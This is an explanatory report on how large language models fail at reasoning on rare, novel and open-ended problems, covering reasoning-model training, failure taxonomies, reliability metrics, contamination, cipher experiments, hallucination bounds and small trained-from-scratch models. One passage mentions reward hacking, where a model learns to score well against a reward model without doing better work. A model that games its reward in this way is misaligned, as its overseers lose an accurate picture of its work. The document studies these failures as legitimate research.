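# Reasoning failures of large language models on rare, novel and open-ended problems, and what they mean for high-stakes use

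## What counts as a reasoning failure and how it is measured

Large language models, which power ChatGPT and similar assistants, are neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Developers train them first to predict the next piece of text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Reasoning means working out a conclusion from the available information when the answer is not already in the question or the model's memory, such as reaching a diagnosis from symptoms or a proof from assumptions.

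Language models reason unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, calls this pattern "jagged". In 2025 models solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, while leading systems still failed at some basic tasks and struggled with unusual problems. Models have improved a good deal since, so any report of a failure needs to include the date and the model's name.

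Do language models reason less reliably about cases that are rare in their training data, tasks that are new to them or problems with no fixed answer? Is this still true of the newest models? If so, what must doctors, scientists, engineers and others allow for before relying on a model where a mistake could have serious consequences?

### How a language model learns and how it answers

Training starts with an immense amount of text from across the internet. Developers split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and feed it to the network in stretches. At each point the network gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights, the strengths of the connections inside the network, so that the actual next token would have had a slightly higher probability. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds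 of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant.

Further training makes it one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from people comparing answers, which shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. That works for tone and helpfulness, but it is a weaker guide to whether a long calculation is right, since a wrong calculation can read just as well.

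Reinforcement learning on checkable problems replaces the judge with a verifier, a program or procedure that can confirm an answer without relying on the model that produced it. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, moving straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. For mathematics, a rule compared the final result with the known one, and for programming, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The model also earned a reward for keeping to a set format, but the reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning that led to the answer.

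The algorithm then compared each answer with the other 15. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the other 12 are wrong and score 0 (ignoring the format reward). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore depends on problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

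During training, the model's answers grew longer, although nobody had rewarded length. It used hundreds and then thousands of tokens to check its steps and try other approaches, presumably because such answers were right more often. Most of the training methods already existed. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the core change in training a reasoning model is far more reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with the other steps in a different order. Some developers use a shortcut called distillation, in which they fine-tune a model on the outputs of another that has already had this training.

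The method needs a dependable verifier, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge is hard to build for tasks such as writing. The substitute is a reward model, a second network that imitates human preferences. But a model that trains against such a network for long tends to find ways to score well without producing better work, a problem known as reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of training its finished model, R1, whereas R1-Zero had trained on checkable problems for 10,400 steps. Other developers may have found better substitutes since, but the difficulty of scoring open-ended work is a reason to expect that this kind of training has improved it less than mathematics.

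A reasoning model is a language model that has learned in this way to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a longer chain means more computation on the question and more chances to break it into parts or drop a bad idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until it drowns. A model without a chain of thought answered "a sugar cube" and explained away the poor fit. A reasoning model's chain of thought went through a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before the model gave the correct answer, a coffee bean. The chain also includes a muddled sentence about why the pencil and the candle seem to fit, but a verifier that checks only final answers would have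 missed it because the answer was right.

Developers can use still more computation at answer time by having a model try a problem several times and choosing the most common answer. The software that manages these attempts, the model's memory and its tools is called a harness. Published scores often measure the combined performance of a model and its harness.

### A definition and three types

The broadest survey of the subject, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), defines a reasoning failure as any case in which a model's responses "significantly diverge from expected logical coherence, contextual relevance, or factual correctness". This definition is based on what a model writes, because nobody can yet read most of what goes on inside one. It is also broad, since "factual correctness" read literally would include errors from plain ignorance, though the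 survey itself classes hallucination (fluent, confident text that is false) as a different kind of failure.

Song and colleagues then sort the failures into three types.

*Fundamental failures* come from how language models are built or trained, and they appear across many kinds of task. The survey's example is the "reversal curse". GPT-4, a model from 2023, could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, though a person would treat the two as the same fact. The usual explanation is that these models learn to predict text in only one direction, and the survey notes that BERT, an older model with a different design, did not show the effect.

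*Application-specific limitations* are failures in one domain where people would expect competence. In one of the survey's cases, which concerns what other people know, Mary picks up a can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside and walks to the supermarket cashier. Models correctly answered that Mary does not know about the mould, but often predicted that she would report it instead of paying.

A model can score well and still have *robustness failures*, where it solves a problem but fails on a version that should make no difference. In the survey's example, a model is told that Jessica is six years older than Claire and that Claire will be 20 in two years, and it correctly answers that Jessica is 24 now. When the problem also says that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age, the model gets it wrong, although the added sentence doesn't affect the answer. Researchers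 check for these failures with altered-problem tests, which change a known problem slightly and measure whether accuracy falls.

The types overlap. Song and colleagues describe some failures, such as a model's tendency to stay too close to the first number it is given, as fundamental in origin and as a lack of robustness in effect. Calling a failure "fundamental" is also a claim about its cause, which a list of wrong answers cannot prove. If a later model with the same basic design stops making the mistake, the label was too strong. Many of the survey's examples come from models now several generations old.

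### Rare, novel and open-ended

Rare, novel and open-ended problems differ in kind. A rare case is a kind of input that seldom occurs, either in the training data or among the cases a system receives. These two frequencies can differ. Medical journals give some uncommon diseases far more space than their few patients would suggest, so a model may have been trained on a great deal of text about a condition that a clinic sees once in ten years. A novel task is one whose rules or structure the model is not known to have encountered in training. Most developers publish little about their training data, so it is often hard to confirm that a task is new to a model. An open-ended task has no single correct answer to check against, so someone has to judge the quality of the result.

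A problem can be rare, novel or open-ended without being the other two. Chest pain caused by a coronary artery that grows from the wrong place is rare, but working out a cause from symptoms and scans is a familiar task, and a good scan settles the answer. The problem is novel if a hospital invented a points system last week for sorting chest-pain patients by urgency and staff ask the model to apply it. The patients are the usual ones and each has one correct score, but the rules are new. Planning care for an 85-year-old who lives alone, has had an ordinary heart attack and wants to take as few pills as possible is an open-ended problem. Textbooks describe many such patients, but there is no answer key for the care plan.

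A footbridge engineer can also face each difficulty on its own. Checking whether a dense crowd could make the bridge sway sideways is rare, because few projects need it, but published methods exist and produce a number. Checking an ordinary beam against a design code published yesterday is novel, but it is a common type of job and leaves no room for taste. Choosing the bridge's shape for a particular river bank is open-ended, because good engineers would choose different designs, but it is everyday work for the profession.

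Code written yesterday is also absent from the training data, so every novel task is rare in that sense, but it is more useful to call a case rare and its rules novel. Real problems are often both rare and novel, or rare, novel and open-ended, which makes it hard to tell which difficulty caused an error. Each difficulty also complicates testing. Rare cases are too few to give a firm error rate, a novel task stops being novel soon after someone publishes it, and open-ended work needs expert judges, who disagree.

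### One try, many tries, every try

A language model usually draws each token at random from the probabilities it has computed, so the same question can get a right answer today and a wrong one tomorrow. Let $p$ be the chance that a single try at a task succeeds. That is pass@1. With $k$ independent tries, the chance that all of them fail is $(1-p)^k$, and so the chance that at least one succeeds is

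$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The chance that every one of them succeeds is

$$\text{pass}^\wedge k = p^k$$

For $p = 0.9$ and $k = 4$, pass@4 is $1 - 0.1^4 = 0.9999$ and pass^4 is $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. The model almost always solves the task at least once in four attempts, but about a third of the time it fails at least one of the four.

The right measure depends on what happens to the failed attempts. If a verifier can pick out the good attempt, as when a program must pass its tests, the bad attempts use only computing time and pass@k is fair. If every attempt reaches a customer or a patient, pass^k is the right measure. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for this reason. It tests customer-service agents, which are language models that act through tools, for instance by changing a booking. *Claw-Eval* (2026), also a test of agents, treats pass@k as an upper bound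 on performance and pass^k as a lower bound. A wide gap between them is a sign of poor floor reliability, which is how consistently a model succeeds on tasks it is able to do, as opposed to the hardest task it can do once.

The formulas hold for a single task with independent tries, but published figures are averages over many tasks. Suppose a model always solves nine of the ten tasks in a test and never solves the tenth. Its pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4 are all 0.9, because repetition changes nothing. Putting the average pass@1 into the formulas would wrongly give 0.9999 for pass@4 and 0.66 for pass^4. For anyone worried about rare cases, this consistent failure is more troubling than random failure, because asking again will not expose the error.

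Testers don't know $p$, so they estimate it from repeated runs. If a model succeeds in $c$ of $n$ trials on a task, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of all sets of $k$ trials in which every trial succeeded. For $k = 4$, nine successes in ten trials give $126/210 = 0.60$. Raising 9/10 to the fourth power gives 0.66, and this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

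A high pass@k with a low pass@1 means the model can produce a solution but usually does not. Reinforcement learning can sometimes close the gap by making successful attempts more common. But *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that pass@k describes the current model and does not predict or limit what it could do after more training.

### What a right or wrong answer can hide

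A model may answer a test problem correctly because it has memorised the answer. Contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data, is hard to prevent. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how it usually happens. People copy a new test into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets, and developers collect those copies along with other web text to train the next model. Restricting access to a test offers limited protection, because its contents can still reach a model indirectly, for example through another model's outputs. Even a small share of test material in a very large training set can distort a score. Testers respond by keeping problems private or generating new ones for each test. They also look for signs that a model has memorised questions, though *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large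 Language Models* (2025) finds limitations in the existing detection methods. Contamination is especially damaging for tests of novel tasks, because a leaked test no longer measures how a model handles something new.

Wrong answers also need to be sorted by cause. Suppose a model gives the wrong drug dose for a child with weak kidneys. It may never have learned how the drug behaves in such patients, which is missing knowledge. It may state the adjustment correctly when asked but leave it out of the calculation, which is faulty inference. Or it may have misread the child's weight on a scanned chart. Song and colleagues describe a similar error, in which a model read a clock showing 5:45 as 9:00. All three errors score zero, but they need different remedies. A reference work can supply a missing fact, but it doesn't help a model that fails to use facts it already has. To tell the causes apart,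 a tester can ask for the fact on its own, or type out the contents of the image and ask again.

The question may also be flawed. One problem in the survey asks how much Zaid has left from a $6,000 salary after he spends two thirds on rent, donates three quarters of the rest and gives his daughter $700. He can't give her $700, because he has only $500 after the rent and the donation. An ordinary language model answered minus $200, and a reasoning model repeated itself for more than 14,000 tokens. The sensible response is to point out that the problem makes no sense, but grading against a numerical answer key would count that response as wrong.

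## Why theory predicts more errors on rare inputs

There are four theoretical reasons to expect language models to make more errors on rare inputs. Training makes them favour probable text, and the training data includes too few examples of some facts. Small errors can also add up over many steps, and a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each token. The last two problems depend more on the length of a task than on its rarity, but they get worse when a case is unfamiliar and the model has no memorised answer to use.

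### The pull of probable text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) start from the task that developers train models to do, which is to predict the next token (autoregression). The "embers" are traces of that training in tasks that seem unrelated to it. McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better on tasks that are common in internet text and on questions whose right answer is probable text. They expected the probability of the question itself to matter less.

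The running example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People in online forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. A shift of 2 is no harder to decode but is about 60 times rarer in internet text.

Suppose a model has to find the original text $y$ behind a coded text $x$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}$$

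$P(x)$ is the same for every candidate answer, so only the two terms in the numerator affect the choice. $P(y)$ is how probable the answer is as ordinary text. $P(x \mid y)$ is how probable the coded text would be if $y$ were the original. For a cipher, this should be 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others, so $P(y)$ would make no difference. But neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so several candidates remain possible, and the more ordinary ones have an advantage because their $P(y)$ is higher.

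Some invented numbers show the effect. With a shift of 13, "emit" becomes "rzvg", while "edit" would become "rqvg". Suppose that "edit" is 20 times as probable as "emit" in the sentence, and that the model has had enough practice with this cipher to treat "rzvg" as 1,000 times likelier to come from "emit". The odds in favour of the right answer are

$$\frac{P(\text{emit} \mid \text{rzvg})}{P(\text{edit} \mid \text{rzvg})} = 1000 \times \frac{1}{20} = 50$$

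so the model gives "emit" a probability of about 98%. With a shift of 2, "emit" becomes "gokv". If the model has had little practice with this shift, it might treat "gokv" as only 10 times likelier to come from "emit". The odds fall to $10 \times 1/20 = 0.5$, and the model now prefers "edit".

This example combines two claims that McCoy and colleagues make separately. The first is that the answer's probability matters when decoding is imperfect, which Bayes' rule explains. The second is that decoding is worse for a rare shift, which rests on the premise that neural networks usually do better at tasks that appear more often in their training data.

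McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 news sentences encoded with each of the 25 possible shifts, telling the model which shift to undo and giving it an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. These are the three most common shifts in a large sample of web text. With every other shift, it decoded less than 3%. Its wrong answers were often fluent. For one sentence with a shift of 12, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". Even with the common shift of 13, GPT-4 did worse when the correct answer was improbable, decoding 51% of ordinary sentences but 13% of improbable word sequences.

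A sorting test makes it less likely that the rare tasks were simply harder. GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. With numbers, where web text mentions both directions about equally often, it scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so sorting backwards was not the difficulty in itself. Similarly, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

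GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which doesn't fit the theory so well because 13 is by far the most common shift in the web sample. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents.

The argument implies that rare tasks are harder for a model, but not necessarily impossible. McCoy and colleagues used plain prompts that did not ask for step-by-step work, and they left the later stages of training out of their analysis. They use Bayes' rule to describe the problem the model has to solve, and do not claim that the model calculates $P(x \mid y)$ and $P(y)$ separately.

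Reasoning models are a harder test of the theory because they are also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the experiments on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared, but many scores were so close to 100% that any gap would have been hard to detect.

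They therefore made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview again did better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. With ciphers, it decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the sentence was ordinary, but did worse on 12, the rarer shift, when the sentence was less probable. We would expect this from the "emit" example, since an improbable answer reduces accuracy more when the decoding is less certain. Some of the extra difficulty appeared only in token use. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but used far more tokens. Three of the five pairs of tasks showed almost no difference in tokens.

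Writing out the steps does not remove the effect. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found that when models decoded ciphers this way, accuracy fell as the shift grew, as it would if each step risked an error. Accuracy was also higher for probable answers and jumped at a shift of 13, which is a sign of memorisation. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) extended the cipher test to later reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini on its low setting. Its method, in which a model works out a strategy and adds it to the instructions, helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because the instructions covered the wrap from "z" back to "a". All these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the experiments show that the effect is real but not how large it is now.

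### Facts that appear once

A model can learn the rule behind a cipher, but no rule predicts a stranger's birthday, so a model can give the date reliably only if it appeared in its training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum error rate for facts of this kind. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI. The derivation assumes that the training text contains no errors, so the minimum does not depend on bad data.

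Their proof turns writing into a yes-or-no problem. Take an equal mix of true statements from the training text and random plausible falsehoods, and ask whether each is valid. Any language model can serve as the judge. If there are $|E|$ plausible falsehoods, the judge accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Then

$$\text{err} \ge 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

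Here $\text{err}$ is the chance that the model writes something false, $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of statements the judge gets wrong, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a falsehood, the model must give the falsehood a probability above $1/|E|$, and so will sometimes write it. If it rejects a true statement, the model has given that statement too little probability. When $\delta$ is small, the missing probability must have gone to other statements below the threshold. True statements there can receive at most $|V|/|E|$ in total, and the rest goes to falsehoods. The factor of 2 arises because each kind of statement makes up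 half of the judge's test.

With birthdays, the judge has no information about people who are missing from the training text. To estimate how often such people will come up, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 statements about birthdays concern someone who appears only once. If so many people appear just once, many more probably have not appeared yet, and Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next statement will be about one of them. The 200 statements are used here to estimate how often missing people will come up, and a model may well have memorised the birthdays in them.

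For $N$ training examples, of which a share $s$ are facts seen exactly once, the bound for arbitrary facts holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

In this version, $|E|$ is the number of wrong answers to each question, or 364 for a birthday (ignoring leap years). If $s = 20\%$, $\delta = 0$ and there are 100 million examples, the second term is about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, so the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With one million examples, the third term is about 12 points and the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%. The usual summary, that 20% of facts seen once means at least 20% errors, leaves out these corrections.

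*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier version of the bound, which did not include questions or the option of answering "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of this earlier bound no longer guarantees any errors once the training set is large enough, and that Kalai and Vempala needed an extra regularity assumption to avoid this.

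Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before. They trained the models on facts about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. This smaller rise is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose too. In a second experiment, they made models overconfident about some facts by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which cut false statements by up to 40% without reducing accuracy.

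A model that is not calibrated in this sense can have an error rate below the bound, and one that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. They expect it from base models because pre-training pushes $\delta$ towards zero, but later training can teach a model to abstain.

They argue that the usual way of grading models discourages admitting doubt. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a model that is 5% sure earns 0.05 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt, so it should always guess. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. The rule-based reward that DeepSeek used on mathematics problems has the same weakness, since an admission of doubt cannot match the known answer.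 The problem is worst on rare cases, where a model is most often unsure.

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p > t$. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure expects to lose a point by answering, while one that is 95% sure expects to gain half a point. This only works if the model can tell how sure it ought to be.

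The bound applies to arbitrary facts, so it has little bearing on reasoning, where a model can often work out an answer it has never seen. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model, counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and found one. Working step by step would not produce a birthday that the model has never seen.

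Older models already showed the link between rarity and missing knowledge. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. Models were more accurate when there were more such documents, and the study found evidence that the documents caused the difference. Larger models did better on rare facts, but they estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to become competitive on questions with little support in the training text. Letting a model retrieve relevant documents reduced its dependence on what it had seen in training. Retrieval is now a common remedy, but it still requires that someone has written the fact down where the model can find it.

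### Errors that add up

Many tasks need a long series of steps, any of which can go wrong. If each step fails with probability $e$, independently of the others, and any failure ruins the result, the chance that all $n$ steps succeed is

$$(1-e)^n$$

A model that is right 99% of the time at each step would get all 100 steps of a task right with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so it would fail at almost two thirds of such tasks.

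If unfamiliar material doubles the error rate to 2% per step, the chance of getting all 100 steps right falls to $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$. Long tasks are also more likely to contain unfamiliar material. If one step in 50 is rare, a 100-step task has about an 87% chance of including at least one.

The formula also gives a reason for optimism. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses it to show that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. The length at which a model succeeds half the time is

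$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-e)}$$

or about 69 steps for a 1% error rate and about 693 for 0.1%. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a minor improvement on a test of single steps, but it allows tasks ten times as long.

The main objection to the formula is that models can detect and repair mistakes. A model might run its code and fix it if it fails, or check an answer by substituting it into the original equation. A caught error need not ruin the task, and a step that checks earlier steps is not independent of them. If a model repairs 90% of its errors before they do any damage, the effective error rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

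Even without repair, the formula fails if the errors are concentrated in a few tasks. A model that gets every step wrong in one task out of a hundred, and makes no mistakes in the other 99, has an average error rate of 1% per step but completes 99% of its tasks, not the 37% the formula predicts.

Dependence between steps can also make failure more likely. A mistake in an early plan, for instance, can affect everything built on it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that accuracy per step does not stay constant over a long task, though models may also correct their mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, describes coding agents that show signs of trouble before they fail and whose failures cluster at a particular stage.

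How well a model repairs its errors depends on whether it checks for them in the right places. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, were not more likely to change course in the middle of a mathematics solution when they were less certain of what to write next. This suggests that the changes were not a response to uncertainty. Larger models may behave differently, and many tasks have outside checks, such as a test suite, that don't depend on the model's uncertainty. But rare cases often have no such check, and a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may not detect its own mistake.

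### What a model can compute before it answers

Most language models are transformers, networks that pass information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A transformer can process many parts of a question in parallel, but its number of layers limits how many operations it can do one after another, however long the question is.

A transformer's fixed number of layers matters when each step of a problem depends on the one before. For example, a ball is under one of five cups in a row, someone swaps the cups hundreds of times, and the model has to name the ball's final position immediately after reading the list of swaps. A person would follow the ball one swap at a time. A transformer that answers at once has to work out the combined effect of all the swaps within those layers.

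*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that such a transformer can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when their gates can take majority votes and their size grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Most computer scientists believe that following the cups for any number of swaps is outside this class, but nobody has proved it.

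A chain of thought changes the limit because the model can write down where the ball is after each swap and read that before the next one. Each new token also gives the model another pass through its layers. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds for a question of $n$ tokens. The second column below ignores constant factors.

| Length of the chain | Tokens if $n$ = 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
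|---|---:|---|
| No chain | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | About 10 | Slightly more at best |
| Proportional to $n$ | 1,000 | Problems like the cups, with a fixed number of possible states |
| Proportional to $n^2$ | 1,000,000 | Whether one place can be reached from another by one-way roads |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Depends on the power | All problems in P, and no others |

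P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. It includes much of practical computing. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on the length of its chain of thought can in principle carry out any computation a computer can.

These results concern what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, which training may not find. The positive results also assume an idealised transformer that differs in a few details from the usual design. The limits apply as questions become arbitrarily long, so a large model may handle 50 swaps in one pass but fail at 5,000. A chain of a million tokens may be possible in theory but too slow or expensive to use.

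These proofs do not depend on how often a problem appears in the training data. Linking them to rare inputs requires assuming that a model can sometimes skip the computation by recalling a familiar answer or pattern, and that it can do this less often on rare problems. If so, a model that answers without writing out steps should do worst on problems that are both long and unfamiliar, and writing out steps should help most on those problems.

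### Predictions that an experiment could refute

These arguments predict that accuracy falls when the right answer is unusual, the facts are scarce or the steps are many. Writing out the steps, looking up facts, using outside checks and rewarding honest uncertainty in training should all reduce these errors. The arguments do not give an error rate for any current model. They are also of little use for open-ended work, since they mostly assume that an answer is either right or wrong.

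The claim about common and rare tasks is the easiest to test. An experimenter can match two versions of a task for difficulty and make both hard enough that the model sometimes fails. If its accuracy and token use are the same on both, the prediction is wrong for that model. A stronger test would train one model on text in which a shift of 13 is common and another on text in which a shift of 2 is common. Each model should do better on the shift that was common in its training text. If both still did better at 13, frequency could not be the explanation. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) offers another approach, which is to ask a model which shift produced a string of random letters. All the shifts are equally plausible, so any consistent preference must come from the model.

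The bound on arbitrary facts is a theorem, so experiments cannot refute it, but they can show that its assumptions do not fit real models. The argument about grading is easier to test. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same questions and penalise wrong answers in only one. If the penalised copy does not say "I don't know" more often when it is likely to be wrong, the incentive matters less than Kalai and colleagues suppose.

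If errors compound at a constant and independent rate, the logarithm of the success rate falls in a straight line as tasks get longer, which can be tested by measuring accuracy at different lengths. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash shift every letter in a string by one place, and compared their accuracy at different string lengths $N$ with curves such as $e^{-aN-bN^2}$. In this curve, $b$ is zero if the error rate is constant and positive if errors become more frequent as the string gets longer.

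The limits on a single pass are harder to test, because a large enough model can solve any finite set of cup problems without a chain of thought. An experimenter can, however, test a model on longer and longer lists of swaps, with and without written steps. If the model was just as accurate without written steps at every length tried, the theorem would still hold, but it would be of little practical use for predicting that model's errors.

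## Experiments on models whose training data is known

When a commercial model fails at a problem, outsiders can rarely tell whether the problem was rare in its training data. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. Nobody outside the companies that trained these models knows how many 8-puzzle solutions the training data contained.

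Researchers can train a model from scratch on data they have made themselves, so that they know how often each kind of case occurred and can change the mixture and train again. But these models are usually small and have learned only one narrow task, so people disagree about how well the results apply to the models behind commercial assistants.

### A puzzle solver that fails on easy boards

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model on the 15-puzzle, which has 15 tiles and one gap in a four-by-four grid. He invented a language of 17 tokens, with one for each tile, one for the gap and a full stop. Each training example listed the starting board in 16 tokens, then the tile moved at each step, then a full stop once the puzzle was solved. An ordinary program, the "teacher", solved a million random boards to produce the examples.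 The model learned to predict the next token, as large models do in pre-training.

The model solved all but two of 3,000 new random boards, and in 2,996 cases it played exactly the teacher's moves. It could not have memorised the answers, because the training examples started from only about 0.00001% of the puzzle's more than ten trillion possible arrangements.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from the solution. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so its confidence did not indicate that they were wrong.

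The easy boards, which people learn first, were rare in this training data because shuffling almost never leaves the tiles close to their proper places. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards have about a 72% chance of including none. Only two boards are one move from the solution, and the chance that the million included either of them is about one in five million.

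Every training solution passes through a nearly solved board just before the full stop, but Bhatia's language writes out only the starting board and the moves. The model therefore had a million examples of how to finish a long solution and almost certainly none of how to start from a nearly solved board. A person looking at the tiles would see the same situation in both cases, but the token sequences are very different.

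This failure helps separate the causes that theory suggests. Errors cannot add up over many steps in a one-move puzzle, and the puzzle needs very little computation, so rarity is the most natural remaining explanation. That explanation also fits the Bayes argument about probable text, because a full stop straight after the starting board would have been extremely improbable in the training data.

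Bhatia published this demonstration on his own website without peer review, and it covers one puzzle. If his explanation is right, adding easy boards to the training data should fix the failure.

### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

A model can also predict familiar cases very well without having learned the rule that produces them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also answers other questions. The force between a sun of mass $m_1$ and a planet of mass $m_2$ at a distance $r$ is

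$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. It did this very well on new solar systems. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead, than if it had guessed that the planet would stay where it was.

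Vafa and colleagues then tested how the model generalised from a few examples of a new task. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's next position depends on the system's state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They made 100 small datasets in which the answer depended only on this state, fine-tuned a copy of the model on each, and compared the copies' answers on other cases. If the model had based its predictions on the state, the copies would have given similar answers for similar states. Instead, they often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

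A second test asked for the force itself. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. With a larger set of simulated systems, they used a program to search for the formula that best described the model's predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

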